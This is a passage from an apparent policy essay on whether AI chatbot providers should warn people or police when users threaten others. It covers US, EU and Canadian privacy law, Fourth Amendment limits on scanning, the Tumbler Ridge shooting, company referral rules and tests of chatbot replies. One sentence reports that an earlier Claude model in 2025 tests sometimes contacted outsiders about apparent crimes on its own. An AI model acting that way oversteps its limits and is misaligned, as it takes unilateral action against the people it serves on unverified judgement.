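The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids American companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications from disclosing the contents of those communications. One exception allows but does not oblige a company to disclose them to a government body if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

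It also doesn't extend to Joanne. The Act defines "contents" to include the meaning of a message, so telling her that her brother believes she is poisoning him would probably disclose them. A doctor has more freedom, because HIPAA lets doctors warn the target of a serious and imminent threat if state law and professional ethics also allow it. If the Act covers chatbots, it restores much of the obstacle that the Texas court found in Thapar's case. Confidentiality would then be stricter for an AI company than for a doctor in the one situation where the question is whether to warn someone directly, which is a problem for Lior's argument.

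Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. Congress wrote it with email in mind, along with businesses that sent their data elsewhere for processing. Neil's messages go to the company's own model, so the company might count as their intended recipient, and the Act lets a recipient consent to disclosure. The Act also protects stored data only if the company holds it solely to provide storage or processing, so this protection may not apply when a company trains its models on conversations. A company could reduce this doubt by asking users to agree in advance to emergency warnings.

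The GDPR lets an organisation use or disclose personal data when this is necessary to protect any person's "vital interests", which essentially means their life. The recipient doesn't have to be a public authority. But for health data, vital interests are a sufficient reason only if the person the data is about is physically or legally incapable of consenting. A reviewer's note that Neil seems deluded is health data, and Neil can probably still give or refuse consent, so the provider would need another ground for passing the note on. The provider has more options with ordinary data, because the regulation's preamble accepts that a company may have a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes to the authorities.

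PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, lets a company disclose information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. The company might therefore be able to warn Joanne, but it would then have to tell Neil in writing without delay. This requirement guards against secret disclosures, but Neil is angry, and a letter saying that the company had warned his sister could put her in more danger.

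| Law | Danger required | Who may receive the information | Notice to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act (US) | Good-faith belief in an emergency involving death or serious physical injury | A government body | None required |
| GDPR, vital interests (EU) | A threat to life that makes the disclosure necessary | Anyone who needs it for that purpose | General notice when the company collects the data |
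| PIPEDA (Canada) | An emergency threatening life, health or security | Anyone who needs it because of the emergency | In writing, without delay |

### Compulsory scanning and the Fourth Amendment

A legislature that wanted more warnings might require providers to scan conversations for signs of danger. In the United States, that requirement could make the provider an agent of the state, and the Fourth Amendment would then restrict its scans. The amendment does not restrict searches that a private company makes on its own initiative.

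Walter Ackerman sent an email with four images through AOL. The company's filter compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of pictures its staff had already identified as child pornography, and one matched. AOL blocked the email, soon closed his account, and sent everything to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as federal law required. An analyst there opened the email and looked at all four images without a warrant. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the center was a governmental body or, failing that, the government's agent, and that opening the email was a search that went further than AOL's own.

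The court treated AOL itself as a private party. The federal reporting law requires companies to report the material they find but expressly doesn't require them to look for it, and a scanning mandate would remove that distinction. The Tenth Circuit relied partly on Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989). In that case, federal rules required railways to give some employees drug tests and authorised other tests. The government conceded that the compulsory tests made the railways its agents, and the Supreme Court held that the authorised tests did too, because of the government's "encouragement, endorsement, and participation". A statute that pressed AI companies to scan without requiring it might therefore also make them government agents.

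This wouldn't make every scanning law unconstitutional. The Court in Skinner upheld the drug tests as reasonable because of the danger of train crashes. Screening the private messages of a billion people for signs of crime would be much harder to defend. Prosecutors usually can't use evidence from an unlawful search, but police can still act without a warrant to prevent an imminent injury. So the police might lawfully reach Joanne in time and then be unable to use Neil's messages against him.

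Ackerman's victory did him little good, because the trial judge again refused to exclude the evidence when the case returned to the trial court. The judge held that Ackerman had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the email once AOL had closed his account (Midpage's summary of the ruling). By that reasoning, a provider that banned Neil before calling the police would also weaken his constitutional protection, which seems strange.

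A duty that applies only to what the company already knows largely avoids the problem. Tarasoff never made therapists into police agents, because they learned of threats in the course of their own work. Voluntary human review also helps, because police may generally repeat a search that a private party has already made, as long as they don't go further. If a reviewer has read Neil's messages, an officer who reads the same ones learns little new, but if only software has flagged them, the officer may be making the first real search.

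### Homicide rates after duty-to-warn laws

Justice Clark predicted in his Tarasoff dissent that patients would stop confiding and that violence would increase. The economist Griffin Edwards tested the second prediction in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and found that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised a state's homicide rate by 5%, or about 0.4 killings per 100,000 people a year.

The design relies on states having adopted these laws at different times, while some made disclosure optional or passed no law. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, a dissertation with an earlier version of the study, sets out the model for 1981 to 2003. In simplified form it is:

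log(homicide rate) = α × mandatory law + β × discretionary law + controls + state effect + year effect + error

The state effect removes lasting differences between states such as Louisiana and Vermont, and the year effect removes national rises and falls. The controls include unemployment, police spending, suicide rates and other crimes, and each state also has its own trend over time. α is then roughly the proportional change in homicides when a state has a mandatory law.

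Several checks were consistent with Edwards's interpretation. When the analysis left out killings by strangers, the estimated effect grew by around seven percentage points, as expected if the laws matter most for victims a therapist could identify. The laws had almost no apparent effect on manslaughter, car theft, larceny or robbery. Homicides also did not rise two years before a law was adopted. Such a rise would have suggested that increasing violence caused the laws.

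Even so, 5% is hard to believe. The dissertation cites an estimate that people in recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share were similar and the laws affected only those people, their killings would have had to rise by half. Edwards replies that the laws may also affect people who would otherwise have sought treatment. That makes the required increase less extreme, but a small group would still have to change its behavior a great deal.

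The timing of the laws is another concern, because many states passed them between 1985 and 1991, when crack cocaine was driving up homicides in some cities much faster than in others. Edwards had federal figures on cocaine arrests only from 1993 and used drug deaths for the earlier years. Econometricians have since shown that this kind of model can give misleading results when states adopt a law at different times, because it partly compares late adopters with states where the law is already having an effect. Edwards also puts all mandatory duties in one category, although some are much broader than others.

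Edwards didn't measure what patients or therapists did. Patients might have avoided therapy or kept quiet in it, or therapists might have turned away anyone who looked dangerous. Discretionary laws had no clear effect on homicides, even though a patient who fears exposure should fear them too, since they also let his therapist call the police. If that result is right, it suggests that therapists were avoiding liability, but the estimate for discretionary laws was too imprecise to be strong evidence. OpenAI's present practice is closer to a discretionary law, and a company under a mandatory duty could likewise protect itself by shutting out troubled users.

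### What patients and users hold back

Surveys of clinicians weakly support Clark's first prediction. Edwards cites a 1978 survey by Toni Pryor Wise in which a quarter of therapists said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts, and a 1993 survey by David Rosenhan and colleagues in which 60% said patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive subjects. As Edwards notes, therapists had a reason to exaggerate because they wanted to be rid of the liability. It is also hard for them to know what their patients aren't telling them.

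Better evidence comes from a randomised experiment by Carol Ford and colleagues (1997), in which 562 Californian high school students listened to a recording of a doctor's appointment. When the doctor didn't mention confidentiality, 53% said they would go back to that doctor. This rose to 62% when the doctor promised confidentiality but explained its limits, and to 72% when the doctor promised it without limits. The students were imagining a visit, though, and few of them were likely to be hiding thoughts of violence.

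Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment in which chatbot users learn that the company may report them. The nearest studies concern privacy in general. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), some participants feared that the government could subpoena their conversations about abortion or that the chatbot would flag them. Yet participants also described how the chatbot's follow-up questions drew out personal details. Tran and colleagues found a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour. Nearly half of the people they surveyed had discussed their health with a chatbot, and over a third had discussed their finances. However, Jonathon Penney (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorism dropped suddenly after the 2013 revelations of American government surveillance, so people sometimes change what they read when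 they think the state is watching.

ChatGPT has kept gaining users since OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it might refer users to the police. This growth suggests that the policy doesn't drive most people away, but it can't show what users who are afraid now leave out of their chats.

The harm from a user's silence also differs from the harm in therapy. Clark assumed that a patient who talks gets treatment and becomes less dangerous. If a chatbot has been agreeing with Neil about the tea, Joanne may be safer if he stops talking to it. But if it has been urging him to have a blood test, she loses the benefit of that advice when he leaves. Users with accurate fears could lose more. Helen, whose former partner really is tracking her, might stop asking for advice if she thought the company could mistake her for Ruth.

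### When the user is right about being watched

Suppose Ruth, who wrongly believes that Martin is tracking her, asks the chatbot whether anyone else can read what she types. The true answer is yes, because software may be checking her messages, and an employee may read them if it flags her. This isn't evidence that Martin can see them, but if a delusion is partly an attempt to explain unsettling events, the answer gives Ruth another event to explain. Soelberg took a blinking printer as evidence of surveillance, and it would have been easier for him to interpret real monitoring that way.

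A duty to warn makes the difficulty worse. If the provider's policy allowed it to contact named persons, Ruth would have reason to fear that her words might get back to Martin, and the chatbot couldn't honestly rule it out. If the policy allowed the provider to contact only the police, the chatbot could truthfully reassure her that the provider wouldn't contact Martin.

If the company doesn't tell users about the monitoring, Ruth could discover it from a news story, a closed account or a police officer at her door, and she would then know that the company had also kept it from her. A notice that every user receives gives her less reason to feel singled out, and feeling singled out is central to a persecutory belief. The result for limited promises in Ford's experiment also suggests that telling users is better, although the participants were students with no known paranoia, and there is no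 direct evidence about people like Ruth. Telling users in advance probably reduces the shock of discovery, but they are still monitored, and a few will take even a general notice personally.

The timing and wording of the notice could matter. Ruth may have clicked past it years ago, when she was well, and a sudden reminder in the middle of a frightened conversation could sound like a threat. The chatbot should at least answer accurately when she asks, and should not tell her that nobody is reading. It could tell her that software checks everyone's conversations for signs of danger, that trained staff may read some of them, and that the company may call the police in an emergency.

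OpenAI has been less open than this about another kind of human review. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that people were reading real ChatGPT prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to help improve OpenAI's models. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the reviewers can't see usernames but can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes suggests where the person lives. OpenAI says a filter removes personal information first, but acknowledges that it can miss uncommon identifiers. When a journalist asked where the company had told users about the review, it didn't answer before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page.

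European law requires more. As Constantin explains, the EU's highest court held in September 2025 that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them about any recipients, even if those recipients couldn't identify anyone from the data.

The same month that the review came to light, September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. They allege that it misled them about their privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. "Proposed" means that a judge has yet to decide whether the two can sue on behalf of other users. (A separate suit from May, described in OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Data Sharing With Meta and Google* (2026), concerns tracking code.)

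The class action is about outside reviewers and consent, so a victory for the users wouldn't necessarily stop OpenAI from reading conversations that its software had flagged as dangerous. The case does weaken one excuse for inaction, because a company that lets contractors read chats to improve its product can hardly say that privacy prevents a trained reviewer from reading a threat against Joanne. But people who feel misled about the contractors will be slower to trust the company about safety reviews.

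### The named person's privacy

Neil's messages are also about Joanne. They record, without her consent, where she used to live, when she left and his belief that she is a poisoner. A contractor or a lawyer in an unrelated case could read them. If Neil had shared a link to the conversation, anyone might be able to. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reports that a researcher found more than 130,000 shared conversations on the Internet Archive. Removing Neil's name from such a record would not help Joanne if hers were still in it.

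In Europe, Joanne could ask the provider for a copy of her data and, in some circumstances, for its correction or deletion. Neil is exempt from the GDPR when he writes about his sister for private purposes, but the company isn't. But a full copy would show Joanne his private fears, and under the regulation one person's right to a copy must not harm the rights of others. She would also have to know that the conversations existed. Companies normally have to inform people when they obtain data about them from somebody else, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A provider would surely rely on that exception, since it might otherwise have to write to everyone its users mention.

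California law gives her less protection. She can ask a large business what it has collected about her, but she can require it to delete only what it collected from her, and all of this information came from Neil.

To protect Joanne, the provider has to use what Neil said in his conversations. If she complains about him, a reviewer has to search them for her name. That is a modest intrusion, and she has invited it. A permanent list of everyone users have accused would be far worse. It would name alleged poisoners and stalkers, most of them innocent, and the police could demand it or hackers could steal it.

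Referring Neil to the police also passes on his accusation. An officer checking whether Joanne is in danger will read that she has been poisoning her brother, and may decide to investigate her. That would be right if there were real evidence. If the provider has none, it should say so plainly and leave out anything Neil wrote about her health, money or relationships that has no bearing on the danger. It still has to include enough of both sides of the conversation for the police to understand his words, as the Brazilian farmer's lawyer argued.

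Joanne might gladly accept this if Neil were about to attack her. But most people named in flagged conversations were never in danger, so they get no protection in return for having a stranger read what someone has said against them.

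## What protection could consist of and when it should begin

The chatbot can make Joanne a little safer by refusing to help her brother find her new flat, and nobody at the company has to read what he thinks of her. Calling the police might protect her better, but the company can't undo the call if it has misjudged him. An escalation policy should therefore require more evidence as the steps become more intrusive and harder to reverse.

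| Step | Evidence it needs | Who decides | Can the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying without endorsing or ridiculing the belief | An accusation against a real person | The model, as the provider has trained it | Yes, in the next message |
| Refusing to help locate or confront the named person | An accusation and a request that would bring the two together | The model | Yes |
| Asking about safety | Fear, anger or an unexplained request about the named person | The model | Mostly |
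| Human review | A software flag or an outside complaint | The provider, through rules it sets in advance | No, because the reviewer has read the messages |
| Limiting or closing the account | A broken rule, or signs that the chatbot is adding to the danger | Software for short pauses, a reviewer for bans | Yes, on appeal |
| Contacting someone the user chose beforehand | A crisis of the kind the user agreed would count | A reviewer, following the user's instructions | No |
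| Contacting a crisis team or the police | For a crisis team, signs of serious illness; for the police, a credible risk of serious violence | A senior reviewer with clinical advice | No, though it can send a correction |
| Warning the named person | A credible risk of serious violence, a confirmed identity, and reason to think the police won't reach her in time | Senior staff with legal advice | No |

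The order is only approximate. For someone who relies on his account every night, losing it may hurt more than a phone call to his mother would. A provider that reads a credible plan to kill someone tonight should skip the gentler steps and go to the police. What Neil has written so far justifies a careful reply, a refusal to find Joanne, a question about what he intends, and review by a trained person.

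### What the chatbot can do by itself

The chatbot has to answer Neil anyway, so it doesn't need to wait for a threshold before replying carefully. If he asks whether it believes him, it can say that it can't know who touched the tea and that a metallic taste has many ordinary causes, including some medicines. He may hear this as evasion, or decide that somebody has tampered with the chatbot. The replies also have to stay careful for six weeks. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI admitted its model's safety performance can get worse in long conversations, which also give a persecutory belief the most time to grow.

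Refusing to locate the named person makes things harder for users who are telling the truth. Helen, whose former partner Martin really did put a tracker on her car, may need his address to have a court order served on him. The chatbot can send her to the court or a victims' advocate, who can help her without relying on a chatbot's judgment about who is stalking whom. Neil could still use a search engine after a refusal, but he would have to narrow down the results without the chatbot's help.

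OpenAI is moving towards refusals that depend on what a user has written earlier. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the company announced the change on 30 October. If a user's recent chats showed warning signs of violence, ChatGPT would be more cautious with information that could be misused. OpenAI did not define the warning signs. Such a rule would suit Neil's request for an address, which looks innocent without the context of the previous six weeks.

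The chatbot can also ask Neil what he would do if he found Joanne. In 2014 Tommy Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and found no sign that asking people about suicide makes them more suicidal. Nobody seems to have tested whether a chatbot's questions about violence make people more violent. Neil might lie, especially if he knows an honest answer could bring the police. His answer could also alert the company to a danger, so a badly designed liability rule might tempt the company to train a model that never asks.

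### Reviewing, limiting and closing the account

Reviewers at OpenAI consider whether a flagged conversation breaks the company's rules and whether the user may become violent. These are different questions. Neil has broken no obvious rule by accusing his sister, so a system that ranked conversations by how badly they broke the rules would rank his low. A policy meant to protect named people should send reviewers any conversation in which the user keeps accusing someone and tries to find them.

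Ending a chat automatically is quick and doesn't require anyone to read it. But a man who thinks his sister has allies against him may decide the company is one of them when the chatbot stops answering. A narrower limit, such as blocking requests for addresses and poisons while leaving the rest of the account open, would avoid some of that risk and let the company keep noticing changes in what he writes. Closing the account makes more sense when the chatbot has been feeding the belief and the company can't stop it from doing so, or when the user is harassing someone with the chatbot's help.

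### Contacting someone the user trusts, or a crisis team

OpenAI announced in April 2026 that adult users would soon be able to choose a trusted contact for the company to notify when they might need support. It already alerts some parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress. Bot Mutiny reports that in July the company began telling parents when it had deactivated a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence.

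Psychiatric services have long used a similar idea, the crisis plan, in which patients set out while they are well what should happen, and often whom to call, if they relapse. Emma Molyneaux and colleagues pooled five trials of such plans in 2019 and found about a quarter fewer compulsory admissions among patients who had one. Those patients wrote their plans with clinicians who knew them, so a name typed into a settings page may help less.

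Neil might well have chosen Joanne as his contact. A vague message saying that her brother needed support could then bring her to his door, even though he thinks she is poisoning him. Before notifying a chosen contact, the provider should check whether the user has accused that person and, if so, notify a second contact instead.

A crisis team is usually a better choice than the police for someone who is ill but has threatened nobody. Denver's STAR programme sends a mental health clinician and a paramedic to some emergency calls instead of police. Thomas Dee and Jaymes Pyne found in 2022 that reports of minor crimes fell by about a third in the areas it served. STAR was designed for calls without serious violence, so it would suit Neil now but not if he threatened to kill Joanne.

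The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* proposes that providers refer threats to the authorities when a human reviewer finds them credible, specific and imminent. Below that level, providers would use their own judgement, and 988, the American mental health crisis line, might support some users. This division is sensible, although a crisis line can do little for someone who refuses to talk.

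Before calling the police, the company has to know where the user is and whether the user is really the account holder. Al-Sibai warned that "swatters" could pose as somebody else, type violent threats into ChatGPT and get armed officers sent to that person's home. A stalker could do the same to his victim. Reviewers should therefore be more suspicious of a hoax when a murder plan appears in a new account's first message than when it follows six weeks of consistent messages.

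### Why warning the named person directly is the hardest step

A provider that wanted to warn Joanne would first have to find her. If it wrote to the wrong Joanne, it would tell a stranger that a particular man was unstable and perhaps dangerous, and it still would not have warned his sister.

The company would then have to decide what to tell her. "You may be in danger" is too vague to act on. She would need to know who the danger came from and what he had done before she could change her routine or ask a court for protection. Each useful detail also reveals something about Neil's mental state, and she could repeat it to his employer or the rest of the family. The company could limit the harm to him by reporting only what he typed, without any diagnosis, though American disclosure law may not let it tell her even that.

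A warning that Neil accused his sister and asked for her address wouldn't be defamatory, because both statements are true. It could be defamatory if it called him delusional or violent and he was neither. Even then, American law generally protects someone who reasonably warns another person of a serious danger, provided the speaker isn't reckless about the truth and tells only people who need to know.

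Retaliation is harder to guard against. Joanne might naturally respond to a warning by ringing her brother to ask what is going on. He would learn that she had heard about his messages, and might conclude that she had been reading them all along. If she really has been poisoning him, the company would have alerted her to his suspicions.

The police can deal with several of these problems, as they did when a Florida man told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage, OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May 2026 federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, which by then also threatened her family. Officers went to check that she was safe. She had kept screenshots, and she told them that he had been jealous and controlling, that she had ended the relationship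 by phone because she feared his reaction, and that he had harassed her ever since.

The visit therefore protected her and gave the police independent evidence. OpenAI couldn't see the man's texts to her, and she couldn't see what he told ChatGPT. According to 박, he had said in March that he would kill her by the end of the month, but the sheriff's office didn't receive the messages until May. The published accounts don't show whether OpenAI or the FBI caused the delay.

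A provider should usually ask the police explicitly to contact the named person, because officers who visit only the user may repeat what happened with Poddar. Writing to the named person directly makes most sense when she has already written to the company, as Jane Doe did, because the company then knows how to reach her. It can tell her that it has passed her report to the police and give her a reference number, without revealing anything the user wrote.

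### Tumbler Ridge and the "credible and imminent" rule

OpenAI had to decide where to set the threshold for calling the police well before the Florida case. In June 2025, its automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. She had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit (OPB).

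The Standard, again citing the Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision and that the company was protecting its reputation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026).

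OpenAI's rule was to refer a user to the police when there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It told the Reuters journalists Cheng and Jones that it kept the threshold high because intervening can distress young people and their families and may raise privacy concerns.

Accounts of what the reviewers found differ by one word, "or" in one and "and" in the other. AP (2026) reported that OpenAI first said it had identified no credible or imminent planning, meaning it had found neither. But O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that "we did not identify credible and imminent planning", which leaves open the possibility that the planning looked credible but not imminent.

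On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed a teaching assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13, injured more than twenty other people, and killed herself. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

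If the reviewers thought in June that an attack wasn't imminent, they were right, since it came eight months later, but the imminence rule still failed. Waiting for imminence makes sense for a therapist, who will see the patient again next week and can act if things get worse. OpenAI had just banned the user, which made it less likely to notice if the danger grew. A company that closes an account over violent planning may not get another chance to judge the timing, so it should decide whether to call the police mainly on how credible and serious the danger is.

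A referral in June might have helped, because the police had information that OpenAI lacked. They knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health problems and had removed guns from her home, though they later returned them. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that a warning from OpenAI could have prevented the killings. That goes further than the evidence, since it is unclear what the police would have done with one more report about someone they already knew a good deal about.

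In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary described a looser rule. OpenAI had changed its criteria "several months ago" so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred, and mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. She wrote that under the new rule the company would refer the account it had banned in June. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Global News asked exactly when the rule had changed and got no answer. The date matters because, if the change came soon after June, OpenAI could have applied the new rule to recently banned accounts.

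In March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). By April, the country's AI safety institute had gained access to the company's protocols (meadowlakeNOW (2026), in *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*). Later that month, Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

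Nobody has reported that Van Rootselaar named a person she meant to attack. Mother Jones, which did not disclose its sources, reported that the first account's scenarios had a "famous real-world mall as the target" (The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026)). She attacked her family and a school instead. OpenAI would have had nobody to warn under a duty to warn identifiable victims, so the case is relevant to the threshold for calling the police but has little bearing on warning someone like Joanne. Her motive is also unclear, and there is no public evidence that she held a persecutory belief.

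It is also a single case, which became famous because it ended in killings. OpenAI presumably banned other people that summer who had described similar scenarios and never hurt anyone, and it hasn't published how many of them it would report to the police under the looser rule. Neil has named a person but hasn't described an attack, so even the looser rule probably wouldn't cover him.

### What AI companies promise to do

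OpenAI has published the most detailed policy and promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with updates every six months. Its transparency figures include 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, which are separate from the company's own referrals. It received ten such requests in the previous six months and disclosed data in response to one of them.

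Anthropic, which makes Claude, is less open about when it contacts the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counted two referrals of Claude conversations in six weeks and found no published threshold for either. One user had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. A week later, The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) counted at least nine police reports that year about threats to Anthropic's staff and offices, five of them involving threats typed to Claude. The company gave police users' identifying details even when its security staff doubted the threats were credible.

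In these cases, the people threatened worked for the company that held the messages. Anthropic was entitled to report the threats, as anyone may report a threat against themselves. But if a doubtful threat against an employee is enough for a police report, the company would need a good reason to demand stronger evidence before reporting a threat against a user's sister. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, but that total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how the company treats threats.

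Google's general policy on government requests allows it to give information to the authorities when it reasonably believes this could prevent death or serious physical harm, and its examples include school shootings and kidnappings. Google doesn't appear to have published a separate rule for referring threats typed to Gemini, or a count of such threats. Meta works with the police under its Facebook and Instagram standards when it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm, but it wrote that rule mainly for posts that other people can see.

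Companies also publish rules for their models' behaviour, and these leave reporting to people. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the model to acknowledge a distressed user's feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs, and forbids it to act on its own as an enforcer of the law. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, requires Claude to refer users to emergency services when life is at risk but asks it to rule out reporting people without authorisation, because its judgement isn't yet good enough. Anthropic had reason for concern, since in tests in 2025 an earlier Claude model with access to email sometimes contacted outsiders about apparent crimes. A model that could phone Joanne by itself would act faster than a reviewer, but would have only Neil's word to act on.

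### Duties to report in present and proposed law

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Under the bill, a regulated chatbot service would have to interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expresses an intention to kill or seriously harm someone, and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that the bill would require companies to publish their safety policies and statistics but not to report incidents. The regulator could impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

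The bill would also make chatbot services disclose their thresholds for reporting a crisis, according to To Do Canada. The law firm Osler notes that the bill would not oblige companies to search for harmful content. The bill would do little to protect Joanne at present, because Neil has expressed no intention to hurt her. If he did, the bill would put him in touch with a counsellor, but nobody would have to tell her or the police.

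British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). In September she also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. The law professor Robert Diab thinks that is unnecessary because existing offences and the bill's new duties would give prosecutors adequate tools. Parliament had not passed the bill by 29 September, though Diab thought it was likely to pass (The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026)). DLA Piper expects that even if the bill passes quickly, it could take years to write the regulations needed for all of it to take effect.

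American states have focused on danger to the user. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also deals with suicide and self-harm. Neither law requires a company to tell anyone that a user has threatened someone else.

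In Europe, the Digital Services Act and German criminal law already impose some duties to report threats to life. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules under which, if a user spoke of suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Unusually, the draft would make something like a trusted contact compulsory, but this measure also protects the user rather than anyone the user accuses.

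### Whether reporting should be compulsory

The best argument for a mandatory duty is that it would take the decision about whether to report a user away from executives with a commercial interest in it. A company that reports its users may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a common rule would remove that advantage. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that restricting who can use chatbots would leave a "governance gap", because it wouldn't specify what companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour. A clear rule might also protect employees like those at OpenAI who wanted to call the police but could appeal only to company policy.

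A mandatory duty would also push companies to report whenever they were unsure, because they would be penalised for failing to report. New York's SAFE Act had that effect on clinicians. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned Cheng and Jones that AI companies might become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement", and that marginalised groups would suffer most from the loss of privacy. Limiting the duty to credible threats that a human reviewer has read could reduce this problem.

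That narrower duty might not cover the case that prompted the demand for it. Van Rootselaar named no victim, and OpenAI's leaders didn't think her plans met their test. A legislature that wanted to be sure of covering her case would have to drop the requirements for an identifiable victim and any sign of timing. The rule would then cover a great many people who write about shootings and never carry one out.

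A permissive rule would let companies report a danger and protect them from being sued if they did so in good faith. American law already gives companies limited immunity of this kind when they report child sexual abuse material. Under such a rule, a provider could call the police about Neil without fearing a lawsuit from him if he turned out to be harmless. But Joanne would depend on the company's goodwill, and immunity for mistakes gives a company less reason to avoid them. A legislature could limit the immunity to companies that have a trained person read the conversation before reporting it, send both sides of it, and regularly publish how many referrals they make and what comes of them.

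Others would leave the law on reporting alone. The Canadian law professor Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argued for requiring transparency from AI companies instead of police reports. Waiting has some merit, because OpenAI loosened its own rule without a law requiring it to, and nobody outside the company yet knows how often its referrals are right. Yet OpenAI made its commitments to Canada after ministers threatened to legislate (The Logic), and a company can withdraw such commitments when the pressure fades.

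A permissive rule with conditions on the immunity fits the present evidence best of these options. It would get the missing figures published before a legislature decided how much to compel. There is already a reasonable case for one requirement, that the company tell the police when a trained reviewer has read a threat to kill an identifiable person and believes it. Few false alarms would meet that test, and the most plausible reasons for staying silent would be the company's own convenience or reputation.

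## How an escalation policy could be tested

No AI company appears to have published a test of its decisions to call the police, so outsiders cannot check whether even that narrow requirement would produce few false alarms. Such a test would need separate scores for the chatbot's reply, the company's decision to escalate, and what happens afterwards, because a single score would hide which part had failed. A chatbot might answer Neil perfectly while the company's software overlooks his request for Joanne's address. Or the company might promptly refer him to the police, who then visit him without ever speaking to her.

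Nearly all the published research tests chatbots' replies. Anyone can message a chatbot and read its replies, but only the provider can see its own alerts and what its reviewers did with them.

### Published tests of chatbot replies

In June and July 2026, Peart and colleagues ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models to compare warning signs given together with the same signs scattered over 21 turns. They wrote nine sets of five worrying remarks, covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of seriousness. Two support workers from a London mental health service independently chose the reply they would expect to each, on a scale from ignoring the user's distress to putting the task aside to deal with it. The support workers agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the weaker standard in the other three.

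GPT-5.5 met the standard in 59% of conversations when the remarks came together but in only 3% when they were spread out. Claude Opus 5's rate fell from 97% to 87%. GPT-5.5 had often detected a problem, since it at least asked a caring question or gently suggested support in 71% of the spread-out conversations. But the support workers wanted a firmer response in eight of the nine scenarios.

These scores measure only how well each model looked after the user. In the most serious psychosis scenario, the user feels that "people are watching me" and accuses nobody in particular. In the domestic abuse scenarios, the user describes a controlling boyfriend, and nobody has to decide whether the description is true. A model could score well by referring Neil to his doctor even if it then helped him find his sister.

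Moore and colleagues came closer to measuring danger to other people with a test called DelusionEval, which they built from the same chat logs as their study of violent messages. It contains 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages each, from 18 users. For each user message, they gave a model the real conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. GPT-5.1 scored the reply for behaviours such as facilitating or discouraging violence. They did not add the new reply to the transcript before testing the next message.

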